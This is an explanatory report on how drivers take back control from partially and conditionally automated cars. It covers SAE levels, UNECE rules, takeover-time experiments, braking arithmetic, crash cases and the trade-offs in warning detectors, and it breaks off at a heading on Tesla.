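# Handing control back to the driver in partially automated cars, and testing unfinished driving software on public roads

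## Who is driving, and how control changes hands

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the driving. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are examples. The driver eventually has to take back control, which is called a takeover, because the system has made a mistake or switched off, or because she wants to do something it cannot do.

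The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typically skilled human could). Partial automation is Level 2. The level applies to the function the driver has switched on, so one car can run at several levels during a trip. It also reflects the roles the manufacturer intended, regardless of how people use the system. If a driver stops watching the road at Level 2, the system is still Level 2 and watching the road is still her job.

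### What the car does at Level 2

The simplest Level 2 systems combine two older functions, either of which alone is Level 1. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on two collisions, describes one such system, BlueCruise. BlueCruise has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, and a hands-free mode that works only on certain mapped motorways at up to 80 mph. Both modes need visible lane markings on each side of the car.

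Conditions like these make up a function's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and markings for which its maker designed it. A Level 2 system cannot always detect that it has left this domain. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the terms for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, requires only that a system "aim to" detect its limits. The manufacturer must document any limit that the system cannot detect, and must satisfy the approval authority that failing to detect it does not make the system unsafe.

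In SAE International's division of labour, the system handles steering and speed, while the driver watches for objects and events and responds to them, because the system cannot recognise some of them. The driver also judges when the system is fit to use, and takes over the whole driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes when its software calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. SAE International leaves it outside the levels because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. Regulation 171 requires it on every car with an approved Level 2 system, but it offers less protection than a driver might expect. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E's emergency braking works only when camera and radar data together give high confidence that there is an obstacle. Ford's representatives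 told the NTSB that they would not expect systems of that generation to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at night and at motorway speed. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

### One motorway trip at two levels

A driver might join a motorway, follow a lorry for half an hour, reach roadworks where the lane markings are missing, and leave at her exit.

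If the car has a basic Level 2 system, she switches it on after joining, and the car keeps its lane and its distance from the lorry. She watches the road throughout. If the lorry swerves and reveals a stopped car, she has to see it and be ready to brake. At the roadworks, the system may detect that the markings have gone, stop steering and alert her. Or it may follow a stray line towards the barrier, in which case she has to notice and correct it. At the exit, she chooses to take the wheel because she wants to leave.

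Level 3, or conditional automation, changes her job on the same road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. Such a system drives instead of her and must handle every situation, including its own failures. She may look away from the road, for example to watch a film on the car's screen. The regulation classes her motorway exit as a "planned event", known in advance, for which the car must issue a takeover request. Roadworks and missing markings are "unplanned events". Their locations aren't known in advance, but they are likely enough that the car must issue a request for them too. The film stops automatically when the car issues the request. If she doesn't resume control, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop.

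SAE International expects a Level 3 driver to stay receptive to a request to take over, and also to obvious mechanical trouble such as a broken suspension, which might not trigger a request. Under its standard, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, whereas a Level 2 driver must be able to act at once. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the driver is ultimately responsible when using driver assistance, and the manufacturer is when driving is fully automated.

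Engineers call it a disengagement when the automation switches off. In Regulation 171, however, "driver disengagement" means the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The NTSB uses the word both ways. It notes that work zones alone do not disengage BlueCruise, and it blames one of the two crashes partly on the driver's disengagement from driving, although the automation was engaged at the time. It is clearer to use "disengagement" only for the automation and "inattention" for the driver, but regulators show no sign of doing so. An April 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 171 still uses the term "driver disengagement" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

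### Four ways a takeover begins

At Level 2, takeovers may most often begin with an override, in which the driver brakes, steers or accelerates of her own accord. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 2,585 drives on real roads, or about six per drive. They excluded cases where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206 in which the car continued along its lane. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, which suggests that most of these takeovers began with the driver's own judgement. These drivers may not be typical, because some of the recordings come from volunteers who run openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also log the car's factory system.

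A driver who overrides the system is the best informed of any driver in a takeover, because she has seen a reason to act and chosen when to do so. But she may not be sure what the car will do next. Hands-free BlueCruise, for instance, stays active when the driver steers, as long as the car remains in its lane. If a car's steering function turns off while its cruise control stays on, the car has gone from Level 2 to Level 1 and still controls its own speed. Misreading such a state is called mode confusion. Regulation 171 removes one source of this confusion by requiring that when the driver switches the system off, the car does not automatically switch to another function that keeps it moving.

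In other handovers, the car issues a takeover request and keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. She knows that she must act and has some time to find out why, but if she has been watching a film, she doesn't yet know where the other cars are or how fast they are closing. This is the standard arrangement at Level 3. It also occurs at Level 2, because Regulation 171 requires the car to inform the driver "with appropriate lead time" of an approaching limit, though this applies only when the system identifies the limit.

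The car may also switch off its assistance with little or no notice. SAE International gives the example of a lane function that loses a camera. The fault message appears just as the steering assistance ends, so even a driver who notices it gets no advance warning and must resume steering immediately. Regulation 171 requires the car to notify her immediately, to end its assistance in a way that she can control and, after a fault, to fade the assistance out gradually where that is safe. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of research, cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of the participants could not keep the car from leaving its lane. This single experiment shows the danger of giving no notice, but 75% is not a rate to expect on the road.

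Finally, the car may make an error that its own software does not detect, which researchers call a silent failure. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps controlling the car although its internal picture of the road no longer matches the road. It has either missed a hazard or planned a path that runs into one. Because the software has not detected the error, it issues no takeover request, and the driver can notice the problem only from the road ahead and sometimes from the feel of the car.

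One crash that the NTSB investigated shows how limited that information can be. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in its lane. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda, but the Ford hit it, killing the Honda's driver. The recorders showed that neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash, and the emergency braking never activated because the system had detected no hazard. In the last five seconds, in which the car covered about 165 metres, the driver looked through the windscreen for at most 0.4 seconds in total and mostly watched the central display. The Chevrolet's swerve was a cue that he could have used only if he had been watching the road.

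The Ford was working as designed. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford said that slowing for them would risk braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses caused by a Level 2 system's inherent design limits, so engineers would not call this a malfunction. The driver cannot tell such a lapse from a malfunction and has to respond to both in the same way.

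### Why the silent case matters most, and why laboratories study another

By definition, a Level 3 system must detect that it is nearing its limits and issue a request to the driver in good time. The definition of Level 2 allows for events that the system cannot recognise and therefore cannot warn about. Errors without warning are thus part of a Level 2 car's normal operation, and the main safeguard against them is the driver's supervision.

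Wang and colleagues write that silent failures are "likely more common and safety-critical" at Level 2 than takeovers that start with a request. Their reasoning is sound, but they are right to say "likely", because silent failures are hard to count. If a driver catches an error early, the car's log shows an ordinary override, and if she misses it and no harm results, the log may show nothing. Wang and Zhou's collection was built from recorded switch-offs, so it leaves out errors that ended without one.

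Existing experiments support this. Wang and colleagues cite one in which lane keeping failed silently, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed further out of lane. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than they did when driving manually. Their own study put 48 drivers in a simulator and gave each of them six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out. In the other three, it was hidden and the driver had to infer it, for instance from a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. The parked vehicle was visible from about 70 metres, a distance a car covers in about five seconds at 50 km/h. Someone driving manually might slow down on seeing it, but someone supervising must also work out whether the car will slow down by itself, and can lose much of the five seconds waiting to find out.

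Most laboratory work nevertheless starts from a request. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that the literature deals mostly with takeovers the system initiates, with a notable gap on those the driver initiates. The reason is largely practical. Wang and Zhou point out that a request gives every participant the same starting point for timing the response, and that a simulator lets the researcher vary the request and the surrounding traffic. A silent failure has no such clear starting point. Timing could start when the software went wrong or when an attentive person could first have seen the hazard, which may be seconds apart.

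This choice affects how far the results apply to Level 2. A takeover time measured from a request shows how quickly people act once they are told to. When a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver must first notice that she needs to act, and the measurement doesn't include the time that takes.

### Why public testing depends on the takeover

In public beta testing, a carmaker gives customers driving software that it calls unfinished, and they supervise it on public roads. Developers of driverless cars similarly have hired test drivers supervise their software. In both cases, the supervising driver is the safeguard against software errors and must take over to keep them from causing a crash.

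Supervision does not stop when software has passed an official examination. The Dutch authority RDW tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for more than a year and a half before approving it for the Netherlands, and it still states that the car is not self-driving. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. (RDW adds that the American version is not comparable, so its approval cannot vouch for the software that American customers use.)

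Testing unfinished software tends to involve the hardest kind of takeover, in which the driver must detect an error without a warning. Developers can fix an error they understand, or at least write a warning for it, but road tests are useful because they reveal errors that developers have not yet found. Laboratories have studied takeovers without warnings least. Wang and colleagues name two crashes in which the car's perception failed while the driver remained unaware of the danger: one in Florida in 2016, involving a Tesla driven by a customer, and one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, involving an Uber test car whose driver was paid to watch the road.

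## How much time a driver needs to take over

Most experiments on how long drivers need start with a takeover request, and researchers use two intervals that begin at that request. Takeover time ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. The time budget ends when the car would reach the hazard, or the limit of what it can handle, if it kept its present speed and lane. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) call the difference between the two the takeover buffer, which is the time the driver has left to deal with the hazard after beginning to act.

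### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet when the car sounds a tone for her to take over because of an obstacle ahead. She has to notice the tone, realise what it means, look up at the road, put the tablet down, and move her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She also has to work out which lane the obstacle is in, how fast she is approaching it, and whether another car is beside or behind her. Then she decides whether to brake or change lanes, does so, and steadies the car in its lane at a sensible speed. Some of these steps overlap, since she can study the road while her hands are still moving.

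Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and divided a takeover into stages of orientation, initialisation and execution. During orientation, the driver turns from her other task to the road but isn't yet fully aware of the situation. During initialisation, she takes in information and starts a deliberate manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Execution lasts until she has finished the manoeuvre. Takeover time ends when execution starts, so a driver with a takeover time of two seconds may need several more seconds to get safely past an obstacle.

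A driver can have her hands on the wheel before she knows where to steer. Liang and colleagues' review cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover scenario to another, perhaps because returning to the controls is largely a reflex. If hands return as quickly in a complicated scene as in a simple one, their return is weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene. A car that checks only for hands can classify her as ready while she is still looking for the hazard.

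Researchers have not agreed on which event marks the end of the takeover time. In Cao and colleagues' collection, 30 papers measured to the moment the automation switched off, 25 to the driver's first manoeuvre, and 14 to the moment a hand reached the wheel or a foot reached the pedal. Experimenters who wanted a deliberate steering movement set the threshold anywhere from 0.25 to 10 degrees of wheel rotation. The usual choice is 2 degrees, or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. A very low threshold may count a hand settling on the wheel as steering, so two laboratories could report different takeover times for the same movement.

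The way a car lets its driver take over also affects the result. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested three ways with 30 drivers in a simulator, at 110 km/h and with a 5-second budget. Taking over by pedal was generally faster and safer than by button or steering wheel, especially when two crashed cars blocked the lane. Drivers who had to press a button took longest in that emergency and came closest to a collision. A driver who brakes has already started to deal with the hazard, whereas a driver who presses a button still has everything left to do. (Each driver met the crash only once, so only about ten people tested each method in the emergency.)

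### What the experiments found

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and the study they usually cite for this figure is small. For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they need not monitor it unless it issued a request. While the drivers did a visually demanding task on a screen, a car ahead hid a crash in their lane. When that car swerved away, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. The crash was then 5 seconds away for half the drivers and 7 seconds away for the rest. The middle lane was free.

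Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers because the crash had caught their attention, leaving 15 with a 5-second budget and 13 with a 7-second budget. With 5 seconds, drivers began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they began to brake after 3.10 seconds and to steer after 3.65. In a comparison group that drove the same road manually without a warning sound, drivers who had 5 seconds first acted 1.23 seconds after the crash came into view, although this average covers only four people.

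Drivers take much longer to resume control when nothing is wrong. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the automation, then resume control when the car prompted them. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the cars were travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those reading the newspaper were slower and varied more. The longest time is not necessarily how long a person needs to get ready, because a reader with no reason to hurry may finish the paragraph first. But some drivers will also delay like this when a car asks them to take over before a routine motorway exit.

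Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies is the largest collection of research on takeover time. Liang and colleagues report that it found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, with the averages for each set ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more, since each set's average combines several drivers. The meta-analysis also found that drivers given more time to take over generally took longer to do so and drove better afterwards.

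Urgency thus explains part of the variation in takeover times. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median difference between takeovers with and without time pressure was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing. But two experiments in Liang and colleagues' review found little effect. One compared time budgets of 4 and 7 seconds and found average takeover times of 1.75 and 1.79 seconds. In the other, takeover times stayed at roughly 2 to 3 seconds with budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. Some participants evidently respond at once whatever the deadline, perhaps because they know an experimenter is timing them.

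Secondary tasks matter most when they occupy the driver's eyes or hands. Talking has less effect, at least on takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds without a task and 2.76 seconds while on the phone. Heavy traffic had a much larger effect, raising the time without a task to 3.52 seconds. A driver who could have swerved into an empty lane has to find a gap instead, so she takes longer to decide what to do. The same experiment found no significant difference between young and old drivers, but another, in which drivers were reading, recorded 3.61 seconds for the young and 4.33 for the old.

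Recent work also suggests that the situation on the road can matter more than the distraction. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over six times each. The hazard was either a pedestrian stepping into the road or a crashed car, and before taking over, drivers were either holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing neither. Drivers took longest to take over when the pedestrian appeared during a conversation, but for a given hazard, the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) analysed how the same drivers handled the car after their first input and also found that the hazard had more effect than the task, with longer and more variable manoeuvres around the pedestrian.

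The order of events weakens this finding. Every participant met the pedestrian before the crash, as Hakiminejad and colleagues acknowledge, so the drivers may have handled the crash better partly because they had just practised. Repeated exposure is a common problem in this research. Gold and colleagues gave each driver a single takeover so that practice would not affect the results, but many experimenters give each driver several to get more data from fewer people. A driver on a real motorway may go months without an urgent request, so she will probably be slower than a participant on her sixth takeover in an hour.

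### Faster and worse

In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers using the automation acted about a second sooner when they had 5 seconds to take over instead of 7, but they did not respond better. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was empty. Most drivers in both automation groups braked, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they needed more time to decide what to do. The manual drivers given 7 seconds all simply steered around the crash. Only a minority of those who had been using the automation looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

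When a driver has little time to take over, this limits her understanding of the scene more than her ability to move her hands and feet. She can still turn the wheel, but she may not have time to check the lane she is turning into. If she starts late, she has to turn or brake harder.

The evidence that giving drivers 5 seconds to take over is worse than giving them 7 is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The car's peak acceleration, a measure of how violent the manoeuvre was, averaged 6.81 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.67 m/s² with 7, but with 28 drivers this difference was not statistically significant. The difference from manual driving was much clearer, as manual drivers averaged 2.89 m/s² with 5 seconds and 1.78 m/s² with 7. Even 7 seconds therefore did not make up for having looked away. Gold and colleagues treated 7 seconds as a duration at which the harm from automation was still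 visible, but later experimenters adopted it as a standard.

The choice of measure can also affect how a takeover is judged. The most common measure of collision risk in Cao and colleagues' collection is the minimum time-to-collision, the smallest value reached by the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A driver can raise this minimum by braking abruptly, which makes the takeover look safer but is unpleasant for her and dangerous for anyone following. Any test of a time budget should therefore measure braking force and mirror checks as well as distance from the obstacle.

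### What the seconds mean in metres

Some arithmetic shows why a second or two matters so much. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres per second, so a 7-second budget corresponds to about 233 metres. Let v be the speed in metres per second, T the time budget, t the takeover time and a the deceleration under braking. The car travels v × t before the driver acts, which leaves a distance of v × (T − t). Braking over a distance d reduces the square of the speed by 2 × a × d. The speed at which the car reaches a stationary obstacle is therefore:

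impact speed = √(v² − 2 × a × v × (T − t))

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

A driver who brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², needs 93 metres to stop from 120 km/h. If she starts braking after 2 seconds, she has travelled 67 metres and has 167 left, so she stops with 74 metres to spare. If she starts after 6 seconds, she has 33 metres left. Although she responded within the time budget, she hits the obstacle at √(1,111 − 400) = 26.7 m/s, or about 96 km/h, which is four-fifths of her original speed.

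The table gives the impact speed at 120 km/h for other combinations.

| Takeover time | 5-second budget (167 m) | 7-second budget (233 m) | 10-second budget (333 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | stops | stops | stops |
| 3 s | 63 km/h | stops | stops |
| 4 s | 96 km/h | stops | stops |
| 5 s | 120 km/h | 63 km/h | stops |
| 6 s | 120 km/h | 96 km/h | stops |
| 8 s | 120 km/h | 120 km/h | 63 km/h |

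A one-second delay can turn a safe stop into a severe crash. If a car travelling at 120 km/h is 7 seconds from an obstacle when the driver is alerted, a driver who brakes after 4 seconds stops about 7 metres short, while one who brakes a second later hits the obstacle at 63 km/h. The impact speed is so high because each metre of braking takes off less speed when the car is going fast than when it is going slowly. A car that needs 93 metres to stop from 120 km/h is still going 63 km/h after 67 metres.

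Rearranging the formula gives t + v / (2 × a) as the smallest time budget that allows a stop. The second term is 2.8 seconds at 120 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 60 km/h, so a driver going twice as fast needs twice as much time left when she begins to act.

All of this assumes that the driver immediately brakes at full force, that the road is dry and that the car holds its speed until the driver acts. Real drivers press the pedal less abruptly, so the car needs more distance to stop. It needs less if it starts slowing when it issues the request. Changing lanes can avoid a crash when it is too late to stop, but only if the next lane is free.

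### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

Gold and colleagues' own figures show what can go wrong with an average. In the 5-second group, drivers who braked began after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. According to the formula, the average driver stops with 5 metres to spare, so a designer who looked only at her would approve the budget. But anyone who takes longer than about 2.2 seconds fails to stop. If the times followed a bell curve, that would be nearly a third of the drivers. One who was a single standard deviation slower than average would hit the obstacle at about 30 km/h. (In the simulator, they could also swerve into the free lane.)

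Liang and colleagues note that the distribution of takeover times usually has a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in much less than a second but some people take many seconds. In one experiment they list, at 100 km/h with a time budget of 10 seconds, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. A budget that suits the median driver could leave the slowest driver no time to brake.

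Eriksson and Stanton recommend that designers look at the range of takeover times as well as the average, according to the University of Southampton's announcement of their results, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A sensible way to do this is to pick a slow percentile, such as the time within which 95 or 99 of every 100 drivers respond, and add the time needed for the manoeuvre. Which percentile is acceptable depends on how well the car can protect drivers who take longer by slowing down or stopping on its own.

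The existing experiments are poorly suited to finding that percentile. A sample of 26 or 28 people is too small to show where the slowest 1% begins, although it can show that a slow tail exists. The participants also tend to be young. Gold and colleagues' automated group averaged 27.6 years old, Hakiminejad and colleagues' drivers averaged 27.8, and Karimi and colleagues recruited nobody over 38. None of these groups includes many old, ill or very tired people, who would probably be among the slowest.

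Cars can't always give drivers as long as the slowest response on record, 25.7 seconds, to take over. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in that time, much farther than its sensors can be expected to identify a stopped vehicle, so it can't give that much warning of a sudden obstacle. It can before a motorway exit or the end of a mapped route, because the location is known well in advance. In its account, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society warns against using results from emergencies to design routine takeovers. A 7-second lead before an ordinary exit could make drivers swerve or brake harshly for no reason.

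### Would an adaptive budget do better?

Since drivers and situations differ so much, several researchers want the car to adjust how much warning it gives. In Liang and colleagues' version, the car predicts how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation and adds a buffer. A driver watching an empty road would get a later request than one absorbed in a film in heavy traffic.

This assumes that too much time does harm, since otherwise the car could always warn as early as possible. Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of a takeover first rises with the time budget and then slowly falls. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing if they know they have plenty of time. A study of two-stage warnings gives this some support. Drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their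 other task. But elderly participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The claim that long budgets reduce quality is much less secure than the claim that very short ones are bad.

The literature also does not show where the peak lies. Recommended budgets in Liang and colleagues' review run from 5 to 15 seconds, and subtracting the takeover times leaves an average buffer of 6 seconds. But eight of the eleven experiments in their table recommend the longest budget tested, or more. A team that tests 4 and 7 seconds and finds 7 better has not shown that 7 is enough, so the average buffer partly reflects which budgets researchers happened to test.

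Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to measure the right buffer directly. In a simulator, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 each went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with no traffic, moderate traffic or heavy traffic. Before each request, the driver performed a memory task of varying difficulty, pressing a button when a box appeared where it had been a set number of steps earlier. The driver then changed lanes to avoid the obstacle. Heavier traffic made drivers brake and steer harder and feel less safe. Drivers performed best and were most satisfied when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds.

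The experiment cannot support a general rule that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is best, because the time budget was always 7 seconds and the buffer was whatever remained after the driver took over. A driver who took over in one second had a 6-second buffer, and one who needed five seconds had a 2-second buffer. The result therefore shows only that quick takeovers went better than slow ones. The slow drivers may have done badly because they had less time left, or because they were already less skilled or more confused. To test the buffer itself, researchers would need to give similar drivers different time budgets. Liang and colleagues cite a study that offered buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which drivers preferred 4.

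After each takeover, the researchers also asked how much more or less time the driver would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. From the answers they derived a rule that adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The rule matched what drivers wanted with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Drivers generally wanted longer budgets, so a fixed 8 or 9 seconds might have achieved much of it. The rule also oddly gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds only 8.40.

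Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers in their study never experienced an adaptive budget. A real car would have to predict the driver's takeover time before issuing the request, using signs such as where she is looking, and it would sometimes be wrong. Underestimating her takeover time is much more dangerous than overestimating it. If the car overestimates by a second, it warns her a second early, but if it underestimates by a second, she may hit the obstacle at 63 km/h when she would otherwise have stopped.

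An adaptive system also can't give the driver more warning than the sensors allow. Liang and colleagues intend theirs mainly for situations that aren't urgent, since a car that detects an obstacle late must issue the request or take evasive action at once. The most defensible use of a prediction is only to lengthen a minimum that is already generous. Mercedes-Benz, by comparison, gives its drivers a fixed 10 seconds. If the system predicts that the driver will be slow to take over, the car could also reduce its speed before any hazard appears. A car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds at 120 km/h but takes 8.4 seconds at 100 km/h, and it needs less distance to stop at the lower speed.

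### From Level 3 simulators to Level 2 roads

Nearly all these experiments simulate a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away until the car asks them to take over. An attentive Level 2 driver is already watching the road and knows roughly where the other cars are, so they can skip several of the steps. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, drivers took over faster and more consistently when they had been monitoring the automation than when they had been reading. The times measured for distracted Level 3 drivers are therefore probably longer than an attentive Level 2 driver needs after a request to take over.

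Average Level 3 takeover times may be too short for cases where the system fails without warning, because they leave out the time a driver needs to notice the error. A Level 2 driver whose attention has drifted has as much catching up to do as a Level 3 driver, but no tone to alert her, so using a Level 3 average would dangerously underestimate the time she needs.

Takeover times measured in simulators may not match those in real cars. From 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. The two collections may differ in who was driving, what they were doing and when timing began, so the gap doesn't establish that real drivers are twice as fast. The absolute times from a simulator are less trustworthy than its comparisons, such as the finding that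 dense traffic slows drivers' takeovers.

The braking formula applies at any level if T starts when an attentive driver could first have recognised the hazard and t includes the time she takes to recognise it. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford was travelling at almost exactly 120 km/h. To stop short of the Honda at 6 m/s², its driver would have had to start braking at least 2.8 seconds before the point of impact. At Level 3, a designer can try to guarantee that interval by making the system issue its request earlier. A Level 2 system that has not detected the hazard issues no request, so the time available depends on how far ahead the driver can see and whether she is looking.

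## Recognising a system limit and warning in time

A car can warn its driver only about limits that its software recognises. The software can anticipate a motorway exit long before the car reaches it, but glare, fog and fading lane markings develop along the way, so it has to determine when they have become dangerous. If the software does not recognise its own error, the driver gets no warning.

A warning system can miss a real danger, leaving the driver unaware of it, or raise a false alarm, which interrupts her unnecessarily and makes her more likely to ignore the next warning. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so the designer has to decide which error does more harm.

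### Limits known in advance

To warn of a motorway exit, the car compares its position with a stored map and the driver's route. At 120 km/h, a request two kilometres before the exit gives the driver one minute. The car will fail to recognise the exit only if its map is wrong or it has lost track of its position. False alarms do little harm, because a driver who no longer wants the exit can dismiss the reminder. A quiet early notice followed by a firmer request would help keep the driver from returning to what she was doing.

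The road authority knows where roadworks are before any car arrives, so they should be just as easy to anticipate if that information reaches the car. Otherwise the car's sensors have to detect the barriers at motorway speed.

A crash in Anhui province, China, shows how little time that can leave the driver. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway, killing the three people inside. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car was using Xiaomi's Level 2 motorway function. Xiaomi published a log of the trip on 1 April.

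| Time | What Xiaomi's log records |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | The function is on and the car is travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turning the wheel 22 degrees left, with the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree right of centre and the brake pedal at 38% |
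| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The driver responded about a second after the alert, faster than the average in most laboratory experiments. The impact came roughly two to four seconds after the alert, during which the car travelled roughly 60 to 120 metres. If she had braked firmly, at 6 m/s², a second after the alert, the car would have stopped about 119 metres from where the alert sounded. That would have avoided the barrier only if the alert came about four seconds before impact, the longest interval the log allows. At 97 km/h, the car still had about 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h.

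The log is the company's own account, and it gives times only in whole seconds, so the timings may be inexact. It contains no earlier warning of the roadworks and no explanation of why the car identified the barriers so late. Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

The fiercest public arguments concerned what happened after the impact. Relatives of the dead said that the doors had not opened and that the battery had exploded. Xiaomi denied that the car had caught fire spontaneously, attributing the fire to the force of the collision, and said it could not judge the doors until it had access to the wreck. The driving log cannot settle either question. (Chinese regulators tightened their rules on driver assistance within weeks.)

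### Limits that develop along the way

Lane markings usually fade gradually. Lane-centring software typically assigns a confidence level to its estimate of each line's position, and its designer chooses the level below which the car alerts the driver. Short gaps in the paint are common, so a car that issued an alert at every gap would do so frequently, but one that waits several seconds for the line to return may leave its lane in the meantime.

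Glare and fog are harder to judge because they can hide the hazards the software needs to detect. If an image shows no car, the road may be empty or glare may be hiding a car. The software therefore has to assess the quality of the image as well as what appears in it. It has to do this early, because a driver entering a fog bank may have only the time it takes to reach the nearest hidden vehicle to respond.

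The rarity of dangerous conditions makes false alarms a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests. Let p be the proportion of driving time in which visibility is dangerously poor, h the proportion of that time the detector flags, and f the proportion of safe time it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are genuine is then:

genuine share = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

As an invented example, suppose that visibility is dangerous in one minute out of every thousand. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, or about 1,670 hours, three settings of the same detector might perform like this:

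| Setting | Dangerous minutes flagged (of 100) | False alarms | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (h = 95%, f = 1%) | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Middling (h = 80%, f = 0.1%) | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Strict (h = 50%, f = 0.01%) | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The sensitive setting correctly stays silent in about 99% of safe minutes, yet more than nine in ten of its alerts are false, and the driver gets a false alert about every hour and 40 minutes. She could reasonably conclude that the alerts mean nothing. The strict setting would earn her trust but miss half of the dangerous minutes. A manufacturer that claims to have reduced false alerts therefore also needs to report how the number of misses changed.

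### Tesla's degradation detection

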